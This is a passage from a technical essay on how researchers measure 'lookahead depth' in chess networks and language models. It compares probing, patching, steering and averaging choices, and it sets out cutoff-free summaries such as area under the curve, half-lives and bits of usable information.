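The probing curve has a much smaller dip at the fourth half-move, a move Cruz's probes still find with high accuracy. The first-failure rule would stop after the third half-move on the probing curve only if the cutoff fell in that dip, but on the patching curve it stops after the first half-move at any cutoff high enough to ignore very small effects.

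Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the missing effect at the second half-move. First, the opponent's reply is usually obvious in their puzzles, so the network may hardly need to store it. Second, if the patch suppresses the opponent's best reply, the player's best first move should look at least as good as before, so its log-odds would not fall. A score that measures only the drop in those log-odds is therefore poorly suited to the opponent's moves.

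The corrupted boards may add to the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only activations involved in the difference between the two inputs. If a black pawn would capture the sacrificed knight on both boards, the activation that represents the capture may be nearly the same on both, and copying it across would change little. The same could happen at the seventh half-move if the attack fails earlier on the corrupted board. Part of any decline in the curve may therefore come from which half-moves the corruption affects. A fairer curve would use a separate corrupted board for each horizon, chosen so that the half-move at that horizon changes.

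Backup components could also hide effects. In some language models, when researchers disable one attention head, others take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a chess network compensated to the same degree, a component that contributes 1.5 in log-odds would show an effect of only 0.45. Nobody has measured this compensation for the opponent's replies in chess.

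The invented chess network can illustrate how the two rules react to such gaps. Suppose that patching it gives these invented average effects:

| Horizon h | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds reduction | 3.20 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The depths are:

| Cutoff | Last success | First failure | First failure, player's own half-moves only |
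|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.033 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The last cutoff is what a significance test would give for 22,500 puzzles and a standard deviation of 3. It is low enough that even the opponent's half-moves pass, so the first-failure depth rises from 1 to 7.

Applying the first-failure rule only to the player's own half-moves seems the best option for chess. It still rejects an isolated effect at a distant square, and it doesn't require an effect at the opponent's half-moves, where the score is unlikely to show one. But the researcher should choose this rule before seeing the curve, because leaving out every horizon that fails would make any curve appear to show deep lookahead.

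### Choosing the layer with the largest effect

A patching experiment gives one effect for every layer, and researchers often report the largest. In chess, the choice of layer alone could change the measured lookahead depth. The third half-move's square is important around layers 10 and 11, but after layer 12 the first half-move's square matters most, because attention heads have by then moved much of the information there. A researcher who had chosen a late layer in advance might have found no lookahead.

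Taking the largest effect avoids this, but it biases the estimate upward, just as choosing the layer with the largest probing gap does. If no layer had a true effect and errors were independent, the largest of 15 estimates would still average about 1.7 standard errors above zero. This adds only about 0.03 for all 22,500 puzzles. For a group of 50 puzzles with a standard deviation of 3, it could add 0.7, though the real bias would be smaller because errors in neighbouring layers tend to be in the same direction.

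Ma and Rui had 62 layers to choose from in Gemma-3-27B, with 100 completions per layer. If the true success rate were 2% at every layer and the layers were independent, at least one layer would have about a 60% chance of showing an observed rate of at least 6%. Maar and colleagues choose both the layer and the position with the strongest steering effect, which makes a large effect even more likely to appear by chance.

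Patching all the layers at one position together also avoids choosing a threshold, but it measures the layers' joint effect rather than the effect of each one. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring layers at once, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A threshold chosen for single layers is therefore too lenient for groups of layers.

### Rhymes that only one model takes from the line break

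Ma and Rui's patching experiment with couplets measures the share of completions that switch to the other rhyme, which is a simpler score than log-odds. It uses five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear".

The 63% success rate at Gemma-3-27B's line break comes from the 33rd layer and has a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because Ma and Rui treat the five pairs, not the 100 completions, as the independent units, and the rates for single pairs range from 40% to 90%. The effect might therefore not pass a 50% cutoff on a larger set of couplets. Steering, which they tested on more data, redirected 85% to 95% of the rhymes across layers 30 to 40. With an 80% cutoff, the line break would fail under patching but pass under steering.

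Patching all the layers together gives these rates for some of their models, with 95% intervals that treat the 100 completions as independent:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% [0, 5] | 7% [3, 14] |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% [53, 72] | 7% [3, 14] |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% [67, 83] | 1% [0, 5] |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% [83, 94] | 0% [0, 4] |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% [77, 91] | 67% [57, 75] |
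| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% [66, 82] | 2% [1, 7] |

Probing suggests a lookahead depth of about 8 tokens at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families. Patching supports this depth only in Gemma-3-27B. With any minimum effect above 2%, patching gives no evidence that the other two models use the information stored at the line break.

Ma and Rui state that Gemma-3-27B is the only model whose interval for the line break excludes zero. The printed intervals for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B also exclude it, though they would be wider if the five pairs were treated as the units of analysis. Zero is also the wrong reference level, because a second line can end in the other rhyme by accident, especially if the model rhymes badly. A better reference would be how often this happens without a patch.

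Ma and Rui ran two control experiments at the last word in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. They replaced the activation with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both gave rates near zero, with intervals reaching 17% at most. This rules out general damage as the explanation for the high rates there, but with this many completions, an effect of 10% would be hard to tell apart from damage.

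The high rates at the last word are not evidence of lookahead, even though the patch changes a word many tokens later. The activation at "fright" encodes the word "fright". If a patch changes it to "fear", a model that computes the rhyme only at the end of the second line will still attend back to the wrong word. The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own to rhyme with.

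The effect at the line break also disappears if the patch covers too few attention heads. In Gemma-3-27B, patching any single head had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the two or three heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the last word. Patching five heads together redirected 46% of the rhymes. Copying only what these heads take from the last word redirected 57%, which is 90% of the 63% that Ma and Rui got by patching the whole activation. Testing one head at a time would therefore have missed the line break's role at any cutoff.

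### Forward and backward planning

A model may also store its rhyme in advance without choosing the words before it to suit that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count this as only half of planning. Their definition of latent planning has two conditions for a model's internal representation of a later word:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word, at least two tokens ahead.
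- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be only forward planning, because the model would write "is" either way.

Patching experiments in chess and in couplets test different halves of this definition. The chess experiments measure whether information about a later move changes the present one, which corresponds to backward planning. They can't test forward planning, because the network carries no activations over from one turn to the next. Ma and Rui's score measures whether the later rhyme changes, which is forward planning. A patching depth of 7 in chess and one of 8 in a couplet would therefore measure different abilities, even if moves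 and tokens were comparable.

Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it has to anticipate the noun. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen located internal features that represent the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of their mistakes. Since the noun is two tokens ahead, this establishes a lookahead depth of 2.

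By contrast, the forward effect in couplets was substantial and spanned most of a line. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without intervention.

To test backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from these new second lines and had the model fill it in, still steering it towards the new rhyme. They did the same with the original second lines. The model found the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words leading up to it had apparently not prepared for it. With a cutoff of, say, 30%, the forward condition alone would give a depth of most of a line. Requiring both conditions leaves no clear depth beyond the next token on this task. They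 conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

Maar and colleagues use nearly the same two conditions but find planning in all 23 models they tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. Their backward test also removes the last word of the second line, along with the whole first line, so the model has no rhyme to follow. If the model still fills in a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, the rest of the line must have led up to it. Every model passed, and lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led up to the original one.

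Part of the disagreement comes from the cutoffs. Beating chance is a lenient cutoff, and a line's last few words can be enough to meet it. For example, "light" is a likely word after "bathed in golden", with or without a rhyme. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen found that in their larger models, features for a specific coming word sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night". Both results fit a model that prepares its rhyme a few tokens ahead and writes the earlier part of the line without regard to it.

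To express backward planning as a lookahead depth, a researcher would have to find the earliest word that the plan affects. Maar and colleagues use a measure of this kind, counting the tokens that follow the first large change in the model's next-token probabilities under steering, but it also needs a cutoff to define a large change. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they contribute significantly to the output only at certain points, usually near the end of that line.

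## Averaging before or after the cut

A researcher who has tested many positions can average their curves and apply the cutoff to the pooled curve, or can apply the cutoff to the curve for each position or narrow type of position and average the resulting per-position depths. The two methods generally give different results.

Suppose that half of the invented chess network's test positions are forcing, so the opponent has one obvious reply at each turn, and the other half are quiet:

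| Horizon h | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing positions | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Quiet positions | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pooled | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

With a cutoff of 50%, the depth is 5 for the forcing positions and 2 for the quiet ones, which averages 3.5. The pooled curve gives 3, a depth that neither half has. At other cutoffs the gap can be larger or go the other way:

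| Cutoff | Forcing | Quiet | Mean of the two | Pooled curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Above the untrained network's 0.15 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |

At the 75% threshold, the pooled depth is below the mean depth because the quiet positions lower the pooled score at h = 2 to 0.72. Under the above-chance rule, the pooled depth is above the mean. The quiet positions score only 0.14 at h = 7, but the forcing positions score 0.22, which raises the average to 0.18, enough for h = 7 to pass. An above-chance depth from a pooled curve may therefore describe only the easiest positions in the test set.

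Some of the difference comes from rounding to whole horizons. With straight lines between the points, the two halves cross 50% at 5.09 and 2.08, an average of 3.59, and the pooled curve crosses it at 3.43. At 20%, the average is 5.46 but the pooled curve crosses at 6.50, so rounding can't explain all of the difference.

The pooled depth also depends on the share of positions that are forcing. At the 50% cutoff, it is 2 if a fifth are forcing, 3 if half are, and 4 if nine-tenths are.

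### Smooth averages of abrupt curves

Psychologists ran into the same problem with learning curves. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, an article on category learning, Estes warned in 1956 that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. He concluded that averaged data generally can't reveal the form of the individual curves.

*Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with 100 simulated learners. Each one guesses at first, then starts learning and improves by nearly the same amount on every trial. Because they start learning at different times, the average curve rises smoothly from the first trial, which no individual learner's curve does.

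A decay curve could be smooth for the same reason. Suppose that for each position, a probe is right up to some horizon and wrong beyond it. The pooled score of 0.56 at h = 3 would then mean that 56% of positions have a depth of at least 3. A 50% cutoff would give the median depth, and a 90% cutoff the depth that 90% of positions reach.

Suppose instead that every position follows the pooled curve, so the probe has a 56% chance of being right at h = 3 on each one. The cutoff then sets how reliable the probe has to be. Both networks produce the same table, but only the abrupt one has an exact depth for every position. A researcher could report how those depths vary without having to argue about a cutoff.

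Estes also worked out which curves keep their shape when averaged. As the chapter explains, a curve keeps its shape if each parameter stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal variable, as in a + bx + cx². Exponential decay doesn't qualify, because τ is inside the exponent. Suppose half the positions have τ = 1 and half have τ = 4, with the same A. The pooled lead shrinks as if τ were 2.3 from h = 1 to h = 2, but as if τ were 4.0 from h = 7 to h = 8, because by then nearly all of the remaining lead comes from the slower half.

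Averaging has affected real conclusions. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 subjects learning skills. An exponential curve fitted better than a power function in more than 80% of individual cases, but averaging biased the result towards the power function.

Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives the example of five people who differ in ability but whose error rates rise equally steeply with problem difficulty. If such curves are S-shaped, their average rises more slowly than any of them, because each rises at a different difficulty.

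One remedy is to average along the other axis, by taking the mean of the horizons at which the curves cross a given level, which gave the 3.59. Psychologists who study response times sometimes do something similar. They find the time by which each person has given 10%, 30% or 50% of their answers, then average each of those times across people. This method, called Vincent averaging, usually preserves the shape of the individual distributions. But for lookahead it needs a separate curve for each position or group, each estimated from less data. Estes and Maddox (2005) examined this trade-off between the risks of individual and averaged data in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*.

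### One answer per position

For a single position, the probe either predicts the right square or it doesn't, so its score at each horizon is 1 or 0. A researcher who wants a depth for each position needs a finer score.

She could use the probability the probe gives to the right square. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that squares given a 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. An overconfident probe gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, which brings back the original problem.

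Repeated runs are another option. A language model that samples its tokens can continue the same text ten times, and the researcher can count how often the probe is right. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if the true rate is 50%. The chess network gives the same output every time, so repeating the run adds nothing. Retraining the probe might change its answers, but that would measure how stable the probe is.

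Patching gives a continuous effect for each position, but the effect also depends on the corrupted board. Jenner and colleagues use one corrupted board per puzzle, so a small effect in a particular puzzle may come from an unlucky choice of board. Averaging the effect over several corrupted boards for the same puzzle would reduce this noise.

Noise is especially harmful under the last-success rule. Suppose we apply the rule to single right-or-wrong answers from the untrained network, which is right 15% of the time at every horizon. If the errors are independent, the furthest right answer is at horizon 3.9 on average, counting 0 when there is none. The untrained network would then get a greater depth than the trained network, whose pooled curve gives a depth of 3 at the 50% threshold.

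### Right at one step or at every step

A probe may correctly predict the square of the fifth half-move even if it gets the third and fourth wrong. The pooled curve counts this as a success at h = 5. Someone who wants to know how much of the line the probe can recover would stop counting at the second half-move.

The length of this unbroken run of right answers is the first-failure rule applied to a single position. Its average is a sum over horizons:

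average run = sum over h of P(right at every step from 1 to h)

These probabilities depend on whether errors at different horizons fall on the same positions. The decay curve doesn't contain them because it scores each horizon separately.

If the errors are independent, the accuracies multiply. The probe is right at the first step with probability 0.90, at the first two with probability 0.90 × 0.72 = 0.648, and at the first three with probability 0.363. Adding all eight of these probabilities gives an average run of 2.12 steps. If instead every position that is right at h is also right at all shorter horizons, the probability of an unbroken run to h is s(h). The average run is then 0.90 + 0.72 + … + 0.14 = 3.46 steps, the most this table allows. The least is 1.70, which happens if the errors at different horizons overlap as little as possible.

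Real networks probably fall between 2.12 and 3.46, because some positions are easier than others at every horizon. For example, if errors are independent within each half of the table, the average run is 3.52 for forcing positions and 1.39 for quiet ones. The overall average is then 2.45, compared with 2.12 if the split is ignored.

Luck is much less likely to produce a run than a single distant success. The untrained network's runs average only 0.18 steps. But measuring runs directly requires testing every horizon on the same positions and saving each result.

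The distinction matters for GPT-J because Pal and colleagues scored each later token with the true earlier ones already supplied. Their accuracies were a little under one half, so if errors were independent, their method would recover all of the second, third and fourth tokens only about 11% of the time. That rate could be at most 46.9%, the accuracy for the fourth token.

### Differences between puzzle sets

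Grouping similar positions is a compromise between one pooled curve and thousands of noisy single-position curves. Cruz's puzzle sets, for example, are labelled by which half-moves share a square. Patching the square of the fifth half-move had a strong effect in set 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and barely any in 11233.

In 11223, the opponent captures the piece that made the third half-move, and the fifth half-move then goes to a new square. In 11233, the fifth half-move captures the piece the opponent just moved. If the cutoff lies between the two effects, the last-success depth would be 5 for 11223 and presumably 3 for 11233.

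The same order appears at the third half-move, where the effect is largest in set 112, then 123, then 122. The order holds only partly at the seventh half-move. Cruz suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms for all three.

The weak effect in 11233 might have another cause. The opponent's reply and the player's capture share a square there, so patching that square may weaken both, and the two effects would push the odds of the first move in opposite directions.

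Puzzles within one set can also differ. L12H12, the attention head that carries information from later squares back to the first, matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. Splitting the sets further would capture this difference, but the groups would soon become too small. Cruz already had too few long puzzles to study every seven-move pattern.

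The puzzles behind a curve can also change from one horizon to the next. Puzzles with only three half-moves can't be used to measure the fifth. In a set such as 11231, patching can't isolate the fifth half-move because it lands on the same square as the first. For the seventh half-move, Cruz used a looser collection of puzzles. The weak chess network could give the right first move a probability of up to 20%, compared with 5% in the main collection, and the opponent's first reply no longer had to be obvious. A smaller effect at the seventh half-move than at the fifth may therefore partly reflect the change of puzzles.

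If only the forcing lines in the invented table continue past the third half-move, the pooled score rises from 0.56 at h = 3 to 0.68 at h = 4, and the depth at a 50% cutoff becomes 5 instead of 3. Testing every horizon on the same long puzzles avoids this problem, as Cruz does when he probes all seven half-moves of the set 1123456.

### The share of puzzles that pass

For some of their results, Jenner and colleagues apply the cutoff to each puzzle before combining the puzzles. One experiment concerns attention heads that link squares a given piece could move between. They inspected attention patterns and found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of the network's 360 heads.

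If the third half-move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads might help the network compute the effects of having a rook there. To test this, researchers cut the connections from the third half-move's square in the heads for the piece that moved, except the link to the square the piece came from. In 60% of puzzles longer than three half-moves, this reduced the log-odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

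An average reduction of 1.5, by contrast, could mean that every puzzle loses 1.5, or that 60% of them lose 2.5 and the rest lose nothing. But the share of puzzles in which the network looks past the third half-move could differ from 60%. Jenner and colleagues think other heads are probably involved in lookahead too, so the network may look just as far in some of the remaining 40%. Even in the 60%, the heads for a piece may detect what it attacks from its new square without representing any particular fourth or fifth half-move.

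They also plot the reduction at every percentile of puzzles. This plot is more useful than an average or a single share because readers can pick another cutoff, such as 1.0 or 2.0, and read off the share of puzzles that reaches it.

### Confident and unconfident predictions

For the second token to come (h = 2), the accuracy that Pal and colleagues measured in GPT-J rises steeply with the model's confidence in its next-token prediction:

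| Model's confidence | Accuracy at h = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

The pooled accuracy peaked just above 48%, so h = 2 fails a 50% cutoff. But it passes that cutoff in three of the four confidence groups, and in the most confident group it would pass even at 90%. If all these figures come from the same layer, the least confident group must contain more than a quarter of the test tokens, because otherwise the average would be higher.

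The same trend appears for the third and fourth tokens. With a 50% cutoff, the depth may therefore be at least 4 where the model is confident and at most 1 where it isn't. No single number describes both cases well, and the curves Xu and colleagues measured differ similarly between tasks.

Confidence is a practical way to group positions because it is available before the model writes the later tokens. Pal and colleagues suggest relying on the decoded tokens when the model is confident. But confident predictions may simply occur where the text is easy to predict. A table of word pairs would probably do better there too, so each confidence group needs its own reference level.

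Other ways of dividing the test tokens made less difference or gave less certain results. For multi-token names, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% at the second, third and fourth tokens, similar to the overall figures or slightly lower. When Pal and colleagues sorted the data by the last token of the context, accuracy at h = 2 ranged from 23.3% to 52.1%. The lowest figure is for uppercase tokens with no space before them. Only about 24 of the 1,000 test tokens are of this type, so the 95% interval is roughly ±17 points.

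### Puzzles that passed the filter

Researchers have to choose which positions to test before they average any results. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%. They discarded most of the others because the weak network could solve them, and kept only puzzles that the main network solves.

They had a good reason for the second condition. If the network misses the solution, its activations may not represent the solution's later moves, and it is hard to know which other line to look for. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and a selected set is enough to show that it can look ahead at all. But the depth measured on that set may not be typical of the network's play.

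(The exact filter is hard to reconstruct. For what appears to be the same set of puzzles, Cruz reports different limits from Jenner and colleagues: at most 5%, not 10%, for the weak network's probability of the right first move, and at least 70%, not 50%, for the opponent's reply.)

Filtering changes the mix of positions. Most of the effects are much stronger in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the first move's square, and the filter raised the share of these puzzles from 47% to 83%. If the share of forcing positions in the invented table rose by the same amount, the depth at a 50% cutoff would go from 3 to 4 with no change to the network.

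The head L12H12 may work differently in the other 17% of puzzles. There, cutting its connection from the third half-move's square to the first half-move's square had less effect than cutting all its other connections together. In the full set, cutting that single connection had a much larger effect than cutting all the others. The reversal doesn't show in the pooled result because the 83% dominate it.

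Cruz's study of alternative lines needed an even narrower filter. He looked for puzzles in which the network was uncertain between two first moves but confident about what followed each. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified, or one in 6,700.

### Solutions the network finds but doesn't play

A set of solved puzzles can't show what happens when the network plays the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such cases in the same chess network. They took the activations after each layer, switched off the contributions of all later layers, and used the output stage to convert the result into move probabilities. This gives the move the network would play if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not.

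Sandmann and colleagues collected 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones, using the same difficulty filters for both groups. Probes for the third half-move (h = 3) reached 90% accuracy on the solved puzzles and 79% on the forgotten ones. Both groups pass a cutoff of 75% at h = 3, but a cutoff of 85% would suggest that lookahead falls short of the third half-move in forgotten puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap is probably because the squares are harder to guess.

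Patching the third half-move's square also had an unusually large effect in the forgotten puzzles, though a smaller one than in the solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the right move's low initial probability. In one example, cutting a single attention connection lowered this probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a log-odds reduction of 1.79. That is about as large as the average effect of patching the third half-move's square in solved puzzles. A threshold of ten percentage points would exclude this effect and any other reduction in this puzzle, because the probability starts below 10%.

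So the lookahead seems to work in these positions, and later processing overrides it. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they altered the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that it had missed before but missed 129 that it had solved.

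A depth of 3 therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will act on what it finds three half-moves ahead, and a wrong move doesn't show that the lookahead failed. A study restricted to solved puzzles would have missed thousands of positions in which the third half-move is as much a part of the computation.

The forgotten puzzles include only those where an intermediate layer preferred the right first move and the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. If no layer prefers the right move, the network may not be looking ahead at all, or it may be looking far ahead along a different line. A probe trained on the official solution can't distinguish these cases. A researcher could instead train the probe on the moves the network chooses for both sides, much as the Sokoban studies use the agent's own later moves as labels.

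## Summaries without a cutoff, and comparisons that survive a change of rule

A researcher could avoid the cutoff by summarising the decay curve with the area under it, the rate at which it falls, or the amount of information it represents in bits.

### Area under the curve

The chance-corrected area adds up the leads over the reference level r, each as a share of the largest lead possible:

area = sum over h of (s(h) − r) / (1 − r)

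The invented chess network's leads add up to 2.26 when r is the untrained network's 0.15. Dividing by 1 − r, which is 0.85, gives an area of 2.66, compared with 8 for a perfect probe.

This area is almost exactly the average of the depths read off at every cutoff between 0.15 and 1, with each cutoff weighted equally. That average is 2.67, and it differs from the area by 0.01 because the lead at h = 8 is slightly negative. The score of 0.56 at h = 3, for example, passes 48% of those cutoffs and so adds 0.48 to both the average depth and the area. The area therefore still depends on cutoffs, and weighting them equally is also a choice. Someone who needs reliable predictions would not want a cutoff of 20% to count as much as one of 90%.

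*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses areas under curves to avoid a similar threshold. The methods it compares look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, often by keeping every component whose importance exceeds some level. *MIB* measures how much of the behaviour a method's circuits reproduce at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Half of the horizontal axis lies between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%, so large circuits strongly influence the result. It uses two areas because some researchers want the components that help performance and others want every component that affects it. One method that did well on the second area was less competitive on the first.

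The area also depends on the reference level r. For the invented network, it is 3.39 if r is the blind-guessing rate and 1.95 if r is a raw-board score of 0.25. Stopping the test at h = 4 would reduce the original area from 2.66 to 2.35.

### Half-lives

If the lead decays exponentially, as A × e^(−h/τ), it halves every τ ln 2 steps, or about 0.69τ. Fitting this formula to the invented network's eight scores by least squares gives a half-life of about 1.8 steps. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the leads gives 1.3, but this excludes h = 8, where the lead is negative and has no logarithm. Measured without a formula, the lead falls to half its h = 1 value after 2.25 steps.

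The three answers differ because the curve isn't exponential. The lead shrinks by 24% from h = 1 to h = 2 but by 57% from h = 6 to h = 7, so no single half-life describes the curve.

Ordinary text may deviate in the other direction. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that the information past tokens give about future ones grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. On a logarithmic curve, the amount each token adds falls by about half between the tenth token and the twentieth, but doesn't halve again until about the fortieth. This finding describes text rather than a network's activations, but a network trained on such text might well have a decay curve with a similar tail.

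A half-life also leaves out how high the curve starts. Meteorologists have a comparable measure, the time a small forecast error takes to double. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, trace how estimates of this time fell from 5 days in 1966 to as little as 1.5 days in 2002. Faster error growth alone would shorten the useful range, yet the 2002 study found evidence of skill up to about three weeks ahead, while earlier researchers had expected a limit of about two. The useful range also depends on the size of the initial errors and on what counts as skill.

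### Information in bits

A probe can rule out most of the wrong answers without improving its accuracy. In an example adapted from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, the activations contain a random whole number from 1 to 10, and the target is that number half the time and 0 otherwise. Always answering 0 is right half the time, and a probe that reads the number can't do better. Its lead in accuracy is zero, even though it has narrowed eleven possible answers to two.

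A measure based on probabilities does detect this. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the information that X, here the activations, gives about a target Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y) is the average surprise of the best predictor in V without the activations as input, and H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise of the best one with them. A predictor that gives the right answer probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 6 bits for a uniform guess among 64 squares. In the example with ten numbers, the activations provide 1.66 bits.

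To convert the invented network's accuracies into bits, suppose the probe gives its top guess a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest evenly among the other 63 squares. The leads over the untrained network are then:

| Horizon h | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in accuracy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Lead in bits | 4.62 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 1.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

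With a cutoff of half the lead at h = 1, the depth is 3 in accuracy and 2 in bits.

The number of bits also depends on the family V. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of an encrypted text, which becomes more informative to a limited reader once it is decrypted. Shannon's original measure allows any predictor, however complicated, so decryption does not increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing can make existing information more usable without creating any.

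This dependence on V is partly an advantage for lookahead. The board may already determine the later moves, so only a measure with limited predictors can show that the network has done some of the computation needed to find them. But the researcher must then choose how powerful the probe may be, as she must for accuracy.

When the target is a continuous quantity, such as a later activation, and the score uses squared error, the measured information also depends on the target's units. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that doubling the target's values multiplies the measured information by four. Probes that predict squares or tokens don't have this problem, because squares and tokens have no units.

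### Codes instead of probes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't rely on a trained probe. They give a small language model the beginning of a text and collect its activations at every position in every layer except the last. A separate network compresses all these activations together into one of 256 codes, and is trained to reconstruct them from the code alone. For each later token, another network of the same kind compresses the final-layer activation that determines the token into one of 64 codes.

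They then count how often each early code a occurs with each later code b, and estimate the mutual information:

I = sum over a and b of p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The mutual information I is zero if the early code doesn't help predict the later one. Dividing I by its highest value in the same experiment gives the normalised mutual information.

In the shorter of two path-finding tasks, the method compresses an average of 591,360 numbers into one of 256 codes, and the typical reconstruction error is 75% of the size of the original activations. A low value may therefore mean that the codes lost the information. In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, the method ranked the cases correctly, and its estimates approached the true values as the number of codes increased.

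Counting pairs in a limited sample also overestimates the mutual information, by roughly 11,600/N bits for N samples with these numbers of codes. An appendix gives this bias a minus sign, apparently by mistake, since the estimate can't be negative even for unrelated codes, whose true mutual information is zero. The excess would be 0.003 bits with all four million sentences of the grammar dataset. With 50,000 sentences it would be 0.23 bits at every horizon, which would make a falling curve look flatter.

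The grammar task uses sentences from an artificial language in which nearby tokens constrain each other strongly. The information is highest for the next token and falls to about a fifth of that at h = 11. Training the model to predict several tokens at once slowed the decline only slightly, and the information fell just as rapidly in a larger model with 0.3 billion parameters. A cutoff at a quarter of the peak would give a depth of at most 10, and one at a tenth would give at least 11.

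In path-finding, the information stays comparatively high throughout the longer paths, which have four intermediate points, and peaks at the second point on the shorter ones. The decay constant that roughly describes the grammar models would therefore make no sense here.

### Three scores for one model

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the 0.3-billion-parameter grammar model. Each probe was a small two-layer network that took the activations from the beginning of a sentence and predicted one later token. The probes clearly beat random sampling only for the next token, so the above-chance rule gives a depth of 1. Probes trained to predict the later activation instead of the token had nearly the same error at every distance, so either nearly every distance would meet a fixed cutoff or none would.

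The token probes' input contained about 390,000 numbers for a beginning of average length, which makes it easy to learn accidental patterns in the training data. If the two-layer probe has overfitted in this way, a trained linear probe may do better on new sentences. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that a linear probe could do no better because it is a special case of the two-layer network, but that is guaranteed only for the best possible probes.

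The choice of target also matters. An activation can represent what kind of token should come next without specifying which one. After "the old", for example, it may represent that a noun is likely without representing "house" in particular. The early activations could then share information with the later one without helping to predict the token.

But shared information doesn't prove lookahead either. The model computes its later activations partly from the earlier ones, through attention, so they would share information even if the model had planned nothing while reading the beginning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons within an experiment. Running an untrained model through the same procedure would show how much of the curve comes from this dependence.

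The grammar model could have a depth of 1 by one score and about 10 by another. A researcher who varied only the cutoff on the token-probe curve would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty in the depth.

### When one curve is nowhere below another

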